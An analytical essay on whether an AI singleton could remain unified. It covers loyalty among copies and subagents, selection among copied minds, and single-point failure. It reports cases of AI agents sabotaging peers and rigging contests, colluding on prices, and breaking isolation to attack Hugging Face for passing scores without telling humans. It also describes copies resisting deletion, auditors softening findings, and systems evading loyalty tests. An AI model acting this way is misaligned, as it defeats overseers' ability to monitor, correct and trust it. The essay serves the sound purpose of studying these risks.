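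Caution might do harm much sooner than that. In the main part of their experiment, Liang and colleagues held each agent's values fixed and ran it for 15 sessions on each of six coding tasks. Agents that valued tradition and security did worse on average than agents with no stated values, and those that valued novelty did better. Ignoring ties, an adventurous agent beat a cautious one about 79% of the time. The difference nearly disappeared on one task, a sliding-tile game. These results are only a hint about how a government would fare, because a failed experiment might end a singleton, whereas agents in these tasks lost only some time or points.

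The obvious compromise is to forbid philosophy and allow engineering. Forethought thinks purely technological progress is unlikely to cause drift, and suggests that copies of the AI that had spent little time on a subject could approve each new insight or design before anyone used it. That seems reasonable for better batteries or rockets, but it is less convincing for basic science, since a change in physical theory ruined the goal of de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent. A singleton could leave such research to isolated systems and adopt only the machines they designed, while its rulers kept the old theory. But the rulers would then be using machines they did not understand, and would have to trust the systems that did.

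## Whether copies and subagents would stay loyal

An AI that ruled a whole planet would have to make decisions in many places at once. It could run copies of itself and build subordinates of a different design for particular jobs. Some of these programs would control its weapons, factories and police, so enough of them acting together could overthrow it. The whole collection would count as one agent, as a singleton must, only if it could settle disputes between its parts in a way that no part could successfully defy.

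### When ruler and subordinate share code

Delegating is difficult because the person who does a task (the agent) has other interests and knows things that the person who assigned it (the principal) doesn't. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A shop owner, for example, can't easily tell whether sales fell because the manager was lazy or because it rained. Bonuses, audits and the threat of dismissal reduce the problem, but they cost money and rarely remove it.

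A ruler that delegates to an exact copy of itself starts in a much better position, because it knows roughly how the copy will think. It could also test a thousand copies in a simulated crisis before giving one of them an army. But the copy will soon know things the ruler doesn't, and its situation differs from the start, because it commands the army and the ruler can order its deletion. Its loyalty depends on whether this different situation gives it different interests.

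Loyal subordinates can still make mistakes. Forethought counts a system as aligned with an institution if it pursues the institution's goal well and fails only by accident, never in a deliberate attempt to bring the institution down. This seems like the right standard for stability, because spare copies can make up for an accident, but a disloyal system can wait to act until the spares are least able to help.

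### Goals about oneself and goals about the world

Suppose an AI's goal is "that I survive", and it makes an exact copy of itself. The two files are identical, but "I" refers to a different copy in each. If there is only enough electricity to run one of them, each wants the other to shut down. If the goal had been "that at least one copy of this program survives", both would accept a coin toss to decide which one keeps running.

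Identical copies of an AI can have opposed interests if their goal is self-referring. An AI that wanted to rule the world personally would have a reason to fear its copies, because each of them would want to rule it too. If the goal is impersonal, such as covering the world in forest, the copies want the same outcome and can disagree only about how to get it. The AI would then have no such reason to fear them, as long as it trusted them to plant trees competently.

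A goal about an AI's own reward signal also refers to the AI that holds it, so each copy would pursue its own signal. A singleton with such a goal might keep it through any change in scientific theory, but its copies could come into conflict.

Even slight self-concern could make copies resist deletion. A copy might care mainly about a shared goal but value its own continued running one-thousandth as much as the goal's success. It would then accept deletion only if this raised the goal's chance of success by more than 0.1 percentage points. Among a million copies, deleting any one would hardly ever help that much, so nearly every copy would object to routine deletion.

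Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists easy coordination among the advantages of software minds. It says that a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, could avoid the conflicts of purpose that hamper large human organizations. That seems right, but the definition already includes the common goal, so it leaves open which minds would still share a goal after being copied.

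### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies of human minds could form extremely unified groups, even though human minds have many self-referring goals. He calls a group of related brain emulations a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

Shulman's argument begins with the economic value of deleting copies. Human productivity varies a lot with tiredness, distraction and boredom. The owner of an emulation could save it at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than about an hour. The owner could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, keep the most successful and delete the rest. Both methods work much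 better if the copies don't mind being deleted.

Some people might not mind being deleted. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman notes that the question concerns a person's successors, not copies that exist side by side. Someone could also believe that deletion is death but accept it for a cause, as a soldier might, knowing that other copies will carry on their projects.

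A group could strengthen this willingness, even if its founder cared only about her own future selves. Suppose A is about to be copied into B and C, and she cares equally about both. It is best for her if B and C also care equally about each other, so she has a reason to alter her own mind before the copying to make sure they do. The timing matters because once B exists as a separate person with ordinary self-concern, B would like C to care about B but has less reason to care about C in return.

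Finally, Shulman argues that willing copies could also be trusted. A government could test one saved mind exhaustively, then copy it billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police, with perhaps one officer for every other resident. Each officer would agree to be deleted after working briefly, before its values had time to change. Superorganisms could also police treaties with one another. Joint inspection teams would include copies from each side, any of which could raise the alarm, and regular resets would stop the inspectors from carrying secrets home. Shulman thinks many superorganisms could combine into one singleton by adding members to such a treaty. Its parts would not share a goal, so the singleton would depend on the inspections continuing to work.

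He expected competition to make superorganisms common, but a ruler already in power could create one without that pressure. The idea doesn't depend on copying brains, either. In a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman made a similar case for intelligent software in general and compared groups of related programs to the social insects. An AI with an impersonal goal might make a better superorganism than any human, because it would have no fear of death to overcome.

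The argument is more convincing for a police officer who lives for an hour than for a governor who has run a continent for 50 years, because deleting the governor would erase its experience along with any drift.

### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson accepts that creatures with shared values can coordinate better, but thinks the gain may be small and the drawbacks large. Both evolution and human organizations achieve a lot of loyalty at small scales and much less at large ones. For example, values are more unified in one brain than in a species, and in one firm than in a nation. If shared values gave a large advantage with few drawbacks, we should probably see more of them at large scales.

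He thinks Shulman pictures values as a small file that every part of a large mind can store as easily as any other file. In a real mind, values may be hard to separate from everything else. As parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. Allowing only short-lived copies of one central mind would prevent this, but it would also reduce innovation, since there may be no way to merge what a thousand specialists have learned back into a single template. The template that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

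Hanson adds that strong loyalty may have drawbacks. Genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted human minds to close teams, so pushing them further might make them less mentally agile. Ordinary property rights and contracts could also secure most of the gains that Shulman describes. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer cover its expenses. Hanson concludes that Shulman has shown at most that organizations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's, not that one would cover the world.

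This is a good reply to the claim that competition would produce a world-spanning superorganism. It is a weaker reply to the claim that an AI already in sole control could staff its government with loyal copies. With no rivals, a singleton could innovate slowly and devote substantial resources to checking its copies' values. But it couldn't easily replace loyalty with contracts, because the copies whose loyalty is in doubt would have to enforce them.

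Hanson's remark that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination" still applies to a singleton. A reader commented below his post that a superorganism needs its members to share one particular value, putting the group's orders above their own lives, and that whether they agree about anything else matters little. A million copies who all put the individual first would make a very poor army, even though their values matched perfectly.

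### How copies of current models treat one another

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. With every model tested, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them.

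Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and how the conflict ended depended on the model. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one copy shut the others out or the copies reached no settlement within the four hours. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in some cases after one copy had won by force and then backed down. In several runs, Mythos 5 copies agreed to a contest between their versions. In one of these, the likely winner privately looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own program. The losers still accepted the result and gave up what their users had asked for.

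Having the same mind didn't make these copies allies when their orders conflicted. A singleton could reduce the problem by giving every copy a common goal that outranked its current task. The truces suggest newer models can sometimes work out such an arrangement themselves, but the copies that made peace often asked a human to step in. A singleton would need its own final judge for such disputes.

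Copies also tend to make the same choices, which is different from cooperating. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the others, but all do better if nobody does. Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy in this game and all betrayed one another at once. In another experiment, three to eight agents sold identical goods, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. A singleton might therefore fail to keep itself honest by making teams of its own copies compete, because the teams might collude without communicating.

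If copies tend to make the same choices, revolts could be less frequent but much more dangerous. Suppose each of 1,000 deputies has a 1% chance of turning against the ruler in a given crisis. If they decide independently, the chance that at least 50 revolt together is less than one in a billion billion. If they are copies in the same position who all reason alike, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 revolt. Real copies would have different memories, so they would fall somewhere between these extremes.

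Some evidence also supports Hanson's doubt about coordination. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, and split the facts so that those all four agents shared favoured the wrong one. Groups of Mythos 5 copies chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. When larger groups built a computer game together, appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Some of the newer models avoided conflict mainly by staying out of one another's files. These failures seem to come from poor teamwork rather than disloyalty, and may well become rarer as models improve.

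### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

A much larger case arose by accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the shared message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

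Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined it. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but might help the rest. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their instructions, and some had ethical doubts, but this rarely changed what they did. The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part. A search of the records found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none did.

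Most of the copies wanted the same thing, a way to get a passing score on tasks that were often impossible. Helping the group also helped them, so their cooperation doesn't show that they were selfless. An AI system sorted the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scoring, while only 21 were partly motivated by a wish to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting in detail. The agents that others recruited for risky experiments often had little time left or believed they had already spoiled their own scores. One that still had plenty of time agreed to sacrifice itself after others pressed it, reasoning that its own chances were perhaps already close to zero. Another agent had invented one kind of risky experiment but called off its own when it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit.

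Agents also overwrote shared work, and one gave the others just 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A researcher also said that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigation did not examine how much of their behavior this explains.

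For an AI singleton, the most important fact may be that these agents were subordinates who were loyal to one another and disobeyed the people who had given them their tasks. The copies that serve a singleton could likewise unite around something they all wanted and the ruler didn't, such as an end to routine deletion. A ruler that was another copy with the same impersonal goal would probably want the same thing in their place. But if the ruler were a different and more advanced system, it might face hundreds of copies allied with one another, none of which would inform on the rest.

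### Subordinates of a new design

A singleton could avoid much of this danger by using only exact copies of itself, but it would never get smarter. If it trains new systems, it faces the same alignment problem as the humans who built it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes one form of the problem. Training rewards a system for its behavior, so the resulting system may pursue a goal of its own that happened to earn high scores in training. If it understands that it is being trained, it may behave well on purpose until it is free to act otherwise. An AI that took power against human wishes would have good reason to take this risk seriously, because its own training probably went wrong in this way.

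The OpenAI agents are more recent evidence that training can fail to produce the intended behaviour. Their instructions specified which methods to use, and many noticed they were breaking those instructions but kept looking for ways to get a passing score. This doesn't show that they had a settled goal they would have pursued for years. METR's investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training.

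Forethought thinks an institution could test the loyalty of new systems in simulated situations, especially ones where disloyalty would do the most harm. Testers at least as capable as the system should be able to spot any flaw in the simulation that would show the system it was being tested. If the system is somewhat more capable than the testers, several of them could work together on each decision.

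Some situations, however, are impossible to fake. A disloyal system could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the two prime factors of a particular very large number, which are extremely hard to find but easy to check by multiplication. No tester could produce that signal in advance. A large and lasting change in the real world could serve the same purpose, because it would take too many resources to simulate. Forethought suggests putting a system under close supervision whenever something unprecedented happens, and reading its internal computations to look for hidden intentions. Reading the computations would be more reliable, but it depends on how well anyone can interpret them.

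The ruler would also have to decide who does the checking. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These copies often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One failed to say clearly that an act was malicious and deceptive. A second, asked to review the same act, suggested that the first had made it sound too serious, partly because the other agents had approved the act. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate lying, but they weren't confident that they would have caught it. A singleton might get more honest reports from auditors of a different design, but it would then have to establish that those auditors were loyal.

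### One goal, two readings

A singleton could also split even if every part stayed loyal. Suppose every copy has the impersonal goal of protecting humanity, and people begin to run as software. The copies in one region conclude that these people are human and start building computers for them, while the copies in another conclude that they are only imitations and that the computers waste resources living people need. Each side is still faithful to the original goal but believes the other is about to betray it.

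Devotion to the goal could make such a split worse. A selfish deputy might accept a bribe or surrender to save itself, but a copy that cares only about the goal has no reason to do either. Shulman imagines a war in which an attacker would destroy its enemy but lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism that could soon replace its members would see it as similar to everyday deletion. Shulman presents this tolerance for losses as an advantage over selfish rivals, but if a superorganism split in two, both halves would have it.

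Forethought's remedy for such splits, a central interpreter whose rulings everyone else follows, would also make loyalty easier to check. Supervisors can ask a subordinate to predict the interpreter's ruling on a case and compare the prediction with the actual ruling. They can separately check whether the subordinate wants to obey. Both checks are simpler than finding out whether it has correctly absorbed a complicated set of values. A subordinate facing an unfamiliar case would also have a reason to ask for guidance, whereas one that relied on its own understanding might just act. Where the goal gives no clear answer, almost any ruling is better than none, because everyone can then follow it.

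Besides the damage that one bad ruling could do, central interpretation makes the interpreter a very valuable target, since anyone who captured it would command every loyal subordinate. If subordinates had their own understanding of the goal, some might notice that the orders had become monstrous and refuse. Requiring several interpreters to agree on each ruling would make capture harder, but they would need a way to break deadlocks. Forethought suggests that civilizations long separated could settle their differences by a procedure fixed and stored in advance, and interpreters on one planet could do the same.

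The losing side in a dispute would still have to accept the ruling. A copy with an impersonal goal should obey a ruling it thinks is wrong if the error would do less harm than a fight. The error will do less harm in most disputes, but perhaps not in one about whether billions of software people count as human. The singleton could prevent even such a split by making obedience part of the goal, so that whatever the interpreter rules is correct by definition. But faithful copies would then have no grounds to resist if the interpreter went wrong.

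## Natural selection among copied minds

Natural selection could change the goals of an AI singleton even if none of its copies ever changed its mind. Suppose some copies care slightly more than others about continuing to run, and so leave more successors. After enough generations, most of the population will be of that kind, without any copies having conspired or even disagreed.

Bostrom proposed the singleton partly because selection may push competing groups in a direction that none of them wants, and one agency above them all could stop this. But an AI singleton would itself consist of minds that multiply by copying, so selection might act on it too.

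### The conditions for selection

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) takes its conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ (variation), they must resemble the earlier individuals they came from (inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention), and different variants must spread at different rates. None of these conditions requires genes, so a population of programs can also meet them.

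The Price equation shows how the conditions work together. Let z be some trait of a copy, such as how strongly it resists deletion, and let w be the number of successors it leaves. From one generation to the next, the average of z changes by

Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of successors and Δz is the difference between a successor and its predecessor. The second term covers changes during copying or learning, including most of what counts as value drift. The first term is selection. For example, if a tenth of the copies resist deletion and leave 1% more successors than the rest, their share rises from 10% to about 10.09% in one generation.

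The selection term is zero if all copies have the same trait or if the trait has no effect on how many successors a copy leaves. A singleton could therefore stop selection by keeping its copies alike or by controlling what leads to more copies.

By default, an AI singleton would probably meet all of Lewontin's conditions to some degree. Its copies would start out identical but diverge as they learned, and it might want them to differ. Hendrycks points out that varied groups tend to make better decisions, and that one disease is less likely to wipe out a field planted with several kinds of seed. A singleton worried that one fault could disable all its copies would have the same reason to vary them.

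New copies would inherit acquired traits if the singleton made them from experienced copies. Inheritance would mostly fail if every new copy came from the original file and began with an empty memory. But Hendrycks notes that inheritance doesn't require exact copying, because an agent that imitates a successful one also carries on its traits. Rates of reproduction would differ whenever a copy's traits affected how many copies like it were run later. An official who gave more computers to the most productive teams would create such differences without thinking about reproduction.

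### A variant that starts as one in a trillion

Suppose a trillion copies are running, and one has an inheritable change that makes its line grow 1% faster per generation than the others. After n generations, the ratio of the variant to all other copies is 10⁻¹² × 1.01ⁿ. The ratio reaches 1 when n = ln(10¹²)/ln(1.01), or after about 2,777 generations.

| Growth advantage per generation | Generations until the variant equals the rest | Time if a generation lasts one day |
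|---|---|---|
| 10% | 290 | 10 months |
| 1% | 2,777 | 8 years |
| 0.1% | 27,645 | 76 years |
| 0.01% | 276,000 | 760 years |

Most of this growth would be hard to see. After 2,000 generations, the variant with a 1% advantage makes up only about one in 2,300 copies, but it takes over in about the next thousand generations. A larger population gives little protection, because even with a million times as many copies, the variant would need only about 1,390 more generations to take over.

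The calculation leaves out luck. A new variant can easily disappear before it spreads because its few copies happen to leave no successors. In a standard model of a population of constant size, a variant with a 1% advantage survives this early period only about 2% of the time, so it would have to arise about 50 times before it was likely to take hold.

Nearly exact copying could make that wait extremely long. With 35 stored copies and the voting scheme described earlier, a trillion-bit file has about a 4 in 10¹⁵ chance of containing any error after a year. Suppose each new copy has the same chance of an error. If the singleton makes a trillion copies per generation, a copy with an error appears about every 250 generations. Most errors would do nothing or break something. If one in a million gave a 1% growth advantage, such a variant would appear about every 250 million generations, and one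 would take hold about every 12.5 billion generations. Copying this exact removes nearly all variation from copying errors, but it doesn't affect variation from learning or deliberate redesign.

Another defence is to let only the supreme agency license new copies. If the agency ignores the trait in question when it grants licences, the variant has an advantage only among unlicensed copies. If one copy in a thousand is unlicensed, the average advantage falls to 0.001%, and the variant needs about 2.8 million generations to equal the rest in number. But if the agency licenses more copies of whichever version seems most useful, it selects for seeming useful, which Hendrycks treats as a separate trait from being useful. Either trait can help a product spread.

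The singleton could also find variants and remove them. If it deletes a fraction r of the variant's copies each generation, the variant's relative growth factor becomes 1.01(1 − r), which is below 1 when r is more than about 1%. If it audits one randomly chosen copy in a million each generation, it has about a 99% chance of finding the variant by generation 1,090, when only about 50,000 of the trillion copies are variants. It could then search for the rest. All this assumes that the auditors can recognize a variant.

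### Why competition might defeat unity

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom returns to his earlier worry that software minds that do nothing but work could displace all others. He adds a scenario in which uploaded people hand more and more of their thinking to specialized modules that do it better, until no complete conscious mind is left. He argues that evolution has no built-in tendency to preserve what we value.

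Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes competition among emulated human minds in much more detail. Because anyone can copy a good worker cheaply, wages fall to about the cost of running an emulation, and most of the population descends from a small number of unusually productive people. Hanson is less gloomy than Bostrom about such a world, but both expect competition to determine which minds populate it.

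Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. He lists three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defence, which would let a group ignore its competitors safely. If such a future is inevitable without any of them, then

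P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

If someone assigns 50% to each factor, they must accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future, leaving aside extinction and AI takeover. To get the bound below 1% with equal factors, each would have to be below about 22%. Assadi argues that dismissing the possibility requires a lot of confidence about the future, though he doesn't argue for particular numbers.

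A singleton would satisfy the first condition, but perhaps only for a while. Assadi notes that a world government that lasted a million years and then broke up into competing states would have ruled for a tiny part of the time that life on Earth has left. Over very long periods, the first factor should therefore be the probability that no world government lasts, which could be much higher than the probability that none ever forms.

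Assadi also suggests that technological stagnation would strengthen selection. When technology changes quickly, a practice that suits one period may become obsolete before it can spread everywhere. If technology stopped changing, the same practices would stay advantageous, and even those with only a slight advantage would have time to spread. This counts against stagnation as a way to preserve a singleton's goals, even though it would reduce the number of new ideas that could cause drift.

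Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and armies will favour AI agents that deceive people and seek power. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "never break the law", and will sometimes do better. He expects AI generations to pass so quickly that millions or billions could fit into a human lifetime. He also thinks systems that delegate tend to drift from their goals. Each department of a company, for example, has a reason to preserve itself and make the others depend on it.

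Most of this argument is about a world with many developers, and Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition. The argument applies to a singleton only if similar competition continues inside it. This might happen because even a singleton without rivals has to decide which of its parts get more computers. If it decides by results, a department that quietly bends a rule to improve its results may grow, and its methods may spread along with its copies.

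### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion, because many processes meet them without producing selfish creatures. In the clearest cases of natural selection, small random changes accumulate over many generations, individuals inherit their traits from a few parents, and nobody chooses the winners. In AI development, by contrast, engineers make large changes on purpose, developers borrow ideas from competing systems, and people decide which systems to release.

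Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. An animal is usually considered domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding, which selects for nearly the opposite of selfishness. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, though, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army might want lethal AI. Boudry and Friederich worry most that AI systems could "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry still calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as much as in living things.

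They add that AI systems outside human control might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would still not be blind. An AI singleton could do this by breeding its own copies and rewarding whatever served its goal. Bostrom likewise says that a singleton could deliberately reshape the fitness function, which is the relation between an individual's traits and its reproduction. He also suggests that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms to make its population more diverse if that helped it achieve its goals.

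This seems to be the best answer to the evolutionary argument, but the officials who license new copies in a singleton may themselves be copies, whereas a dog breeder is not part of the population being bred. If some officials slightly favored their own line, that line would grow, and the trait would spread among the officials who were supposed to prevent this. The singleton could reduce the danger by always making its licensing officials from the original file and giving them no say over how many of their own kind run.

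Boudry and Friederich also doubt that deception would let selfishness evolve. An agent that hides its selfishness must already be somewhat selfish. For the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to increase gradually over many generations without provoking an effective response, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. Hendrycks offers a partial reason. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations but have not bred it out, because aggressive people often behave well when they might get caught. This is some evidence that selection against bad conduct can leave the underlying trait in place, though no human society has had anything like a singleton's control over reproduction.

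Selection might also have little effect on AI systems' final goals. Forethought suggests that AI systems might be equally good at gaining resources and power whatever they ultimately want. If so, a copy that wanted to fill the world with forests would compete as well as one that wanted to fill it with libraries, and neither goal would tend to replace the other. Similarly, Assadi mentions that groups could compete hard for as long as they had to and pursue their real values once they were safe. But goals that require spending resources now would still be at a disadvantage. A copy devoted to caring for living people would have less left for making successors than one whose goal could wait.

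### Cells, bees and cancer

A human body contains about 30 trillion cells, all descended from one fertilized egg. It is the most familiar example of a large population of copies that usually acts as one individual, even though cells copy DNA much less accurately than computers copy data. According to figures in Boudry and Friederich, DNA copying has a raw error rate of about one in 100,000 letters, which proofreading and repair reduce to at most one in 10 billion. A human cell has about 6 billion pairs of letters, so at that upper rate, about 45% of divisions would introduce at least one error.

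The body therefore can't rely on accurate copying alone. Each new body grows from a single cell, which removes most of the differences that built up among the cells of its parents. Only eggs and sperm contribute to the next generation, so a liver cell that outgrows its neighbours usually leaves no descendants after the body dies. Most cells can divide only a limited number of times, damaged cells often destroy themselves, and the immune system kills some of those that don't. These defences resemble copying minds from an original file, licensing their reproduction and removing variants early.

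Cancer develops when cells acquire changes that let them escape several of these controls. Cancer cells that divide faster or survive treatment become more common, even though they may kill the body they depend on. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in five develops cancer in their lifetime. One dog cancer spreads through mating, and its cells descend from a dog that died thousands of years ago. A rebellious line of copies could likewise outlast the singleton it came from.

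However, larger populations of cells are not always harder to control. An elephant has many more cells that could start a tumour than a human does, but elephants don't seem to get more cancer. They have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, whereas humans have one. This suggests that a singleton could have an enormous number of copied minds if it strengthened its defences as it grew.

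Animals evolved defences against cancer because those with poor protection died young and left fewer offspring. A singleton could not acquire its defences this way, because it would be the only one of its kind and its first serious failure might destroy it. It would have to design its defences in advance or test them on small, isolated populations of copies. Evolution has also done little to protect animals after the age at which they usually reproduce, and cancer becomes much more common in old age, whereas a singleton would need defences that still worked after a million years.

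Insect colonies show that individuals can also police one another. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males, but other workers eat most of them, and nearly all males in a normal colony are the queen's sons. Since about 1990, a line of workers descended from a single Cape honeybee has been invading colonies of a neighbouring subspecies in South Africa. These workers lay unfertilized eggs that develop into near-identical females, and the hosts don't remove enough of the eggs. The invaders do little work, and the colony eventually dies. Being almost perfect copies gives the invaders a reason to help one another but not the colony.

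Hendrycks mentions less dramatic conflicts. Gut bacteria help us digest food, but some multiply out of control when antibiotics kill their competitors. Even parts of a single genome can work against other parts. Organisms can evidently last a long time with some internal conflict, so a singleton might not need to eliminate selection completely, as long as it kept selection from affecting the parts that could bring it down.

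### Experiments with self-replicating programs

Researchers have also watched selection act on software. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a short program that could copy itself and released it into a simulated computer called Tierra. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), its descendants competed for processor time and memory, mutated, and developed forms of parasitism and symbiosis. The original program had 80 instructions. Some parasites had only 45 and couldn't copy themselves alone, so they used their neighbours' copying instructions. Some hosts then became resistant.

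Ray's Tierra simulation is good evidence that competition among identical programs can produce parasites that nobody designed. But Ray deliberately added random errors, and his programs could reproduce whenever they got the resources. A singleton would presumably prevent copying errors and restrict reproduction, so Tierra shows what could happen without those defences, but not how likely they are to fail.

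Experiments with Avida, a later system, suggest that whoever sets the rewards has a lot of control over what evolves. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami (2003) gave programs extra processing time for performing logical operations, and more of it for harder ones. The hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only that operation, it evolved in none of 50. A singleton could similarly make a dangerous ability less likely to evolve by not rewarding the simpler abilities that lead to it, if it knew what those were.

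Another Avida experiment is more worrying for a singleton. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria tried to stop programs from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each mutant alone in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Programs in the main population eventually reproduced faster anyway, because they had evolved not to reproduce when they received the test environment's inputs.

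Ofria then made the test inputs resemble those in the main environment. Programs evolved that randomly performed only some of the time the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so a few got through the test by luck and reproduced faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction in the main population and deleting any program that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

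These programs were tiny and unaware of being tested. The test deleted only the variants it could detect, so the others were left to multiply. A singleton that tested its copies for loyalty and deleted the failures could have the same problem, especially if the copies were intelligent enough to recognize a test. Ofria's final method suggests that the singleton should also count the running copies of each version, because a spreading variant would show up in that count however it behaved during tests. The count would have to cover every computer that could run a copy, and the counters would have to report it honestly.

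Selection can begin even if nobody writes a program to copy itself. *Computational Life* (2024), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, started with short random programs, mostly in variants of a very simple programming language. In the main setup, the computer randomly paired about 131,000 64-byte programs in each round. It joined each pair end to end, ran the result, which could overwrite parts of itself, and then separated the two halves. Nobody rewarded any behaviour, but self-replicating programs tended to arise, with or without background mutations, and more complex dynamics followed. In the main setup, this kind of transition happened within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of runs.

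The result depends on the programming language. No self-replicators appeared in one of the other languages the team tried, where even a hand-written one was fairly long. In the main language, chance alone may find self-replicators quickly, an issue that *BFF* (2026), a follow-up, thanks Vassilis Papadopoulos for raising. A random 64-byte program is also very different from an AI model with billions of weights, which is very unlikely to form by chance.

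As *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes, the programs in *Computational Life* run under a fixed interpreter, the software that carries out their instructions. They can overwrite one another but can't change the interpreter. A singleton would have a similar safeguard if its copies could not alter the system that assigns memory and computing time. But copies that maintained that system might be able to alter it, and any change that favoured their own lineage could spread with them.

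New replicators in a singleton may be more likely to arise in the notes its copies leave for one another. If a note leads readers to repeat it in their own notes, it can spread whether or not it is true or useful, and small changes in wording may make some versions spread faster. As with drift, resetting the copies would not help unless the singleton also cleared or checked their notes.

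## Errors and self-inflicted catastrophe under one decision-maker

An AI singleton can destroy itself by mistake even if its goal never changes and all its subordinates share that goal. Suppose it installs a new control program in every power station, wrongly believing that the program will work. A flaw in the program could shut down all the stations at once, along with the machines needed to restart them.

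Forethought treats mistakes by loyal systems as a small danger because spare copies elsewhere can make up for them. This is convincing only for accidents that leave some copies running, and the power station error would leave none running.

### One ruler or ten

A failing singleton has no healthier society outside it to overtake it or serve as an example. Bostrom adds that nobody could invade it or emigrate from it, and no foreign inventions could reach it: "All the eggs are in one basket." In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson similarly calls global governance a single point of failure that raises the risk of "global suicide".

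Having no rivals could either lengthen or shorten a singleton's rule. Rivals can invade and destroy a failing state, so a bad ruler without them might survive much longer. But a ruler with no other states to compare itself to may not discover that a policy is failing until the damage is fatal.

Suppose any independent government has a 1% chance per century of making a ruinous error. A single world ruler then has a 1% chance per century of losing everything. The risk for ten independent governments depends on how far their errors spread.

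| Arrangement | Chance of total loss in the first century | Time until total loss is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 1% | 6,900 years |
| Ten governments, errors stay local, survivors rebuild ruined regions within a century | 1 in 10²⁰ | 7 billion trillion years |
| Ten governments, errors stay local, nobody rebuilds | 1 in 10²⁰ | 27,000 years |
| Ten governments, any error destroys everyone | 9.6% | 690 years |

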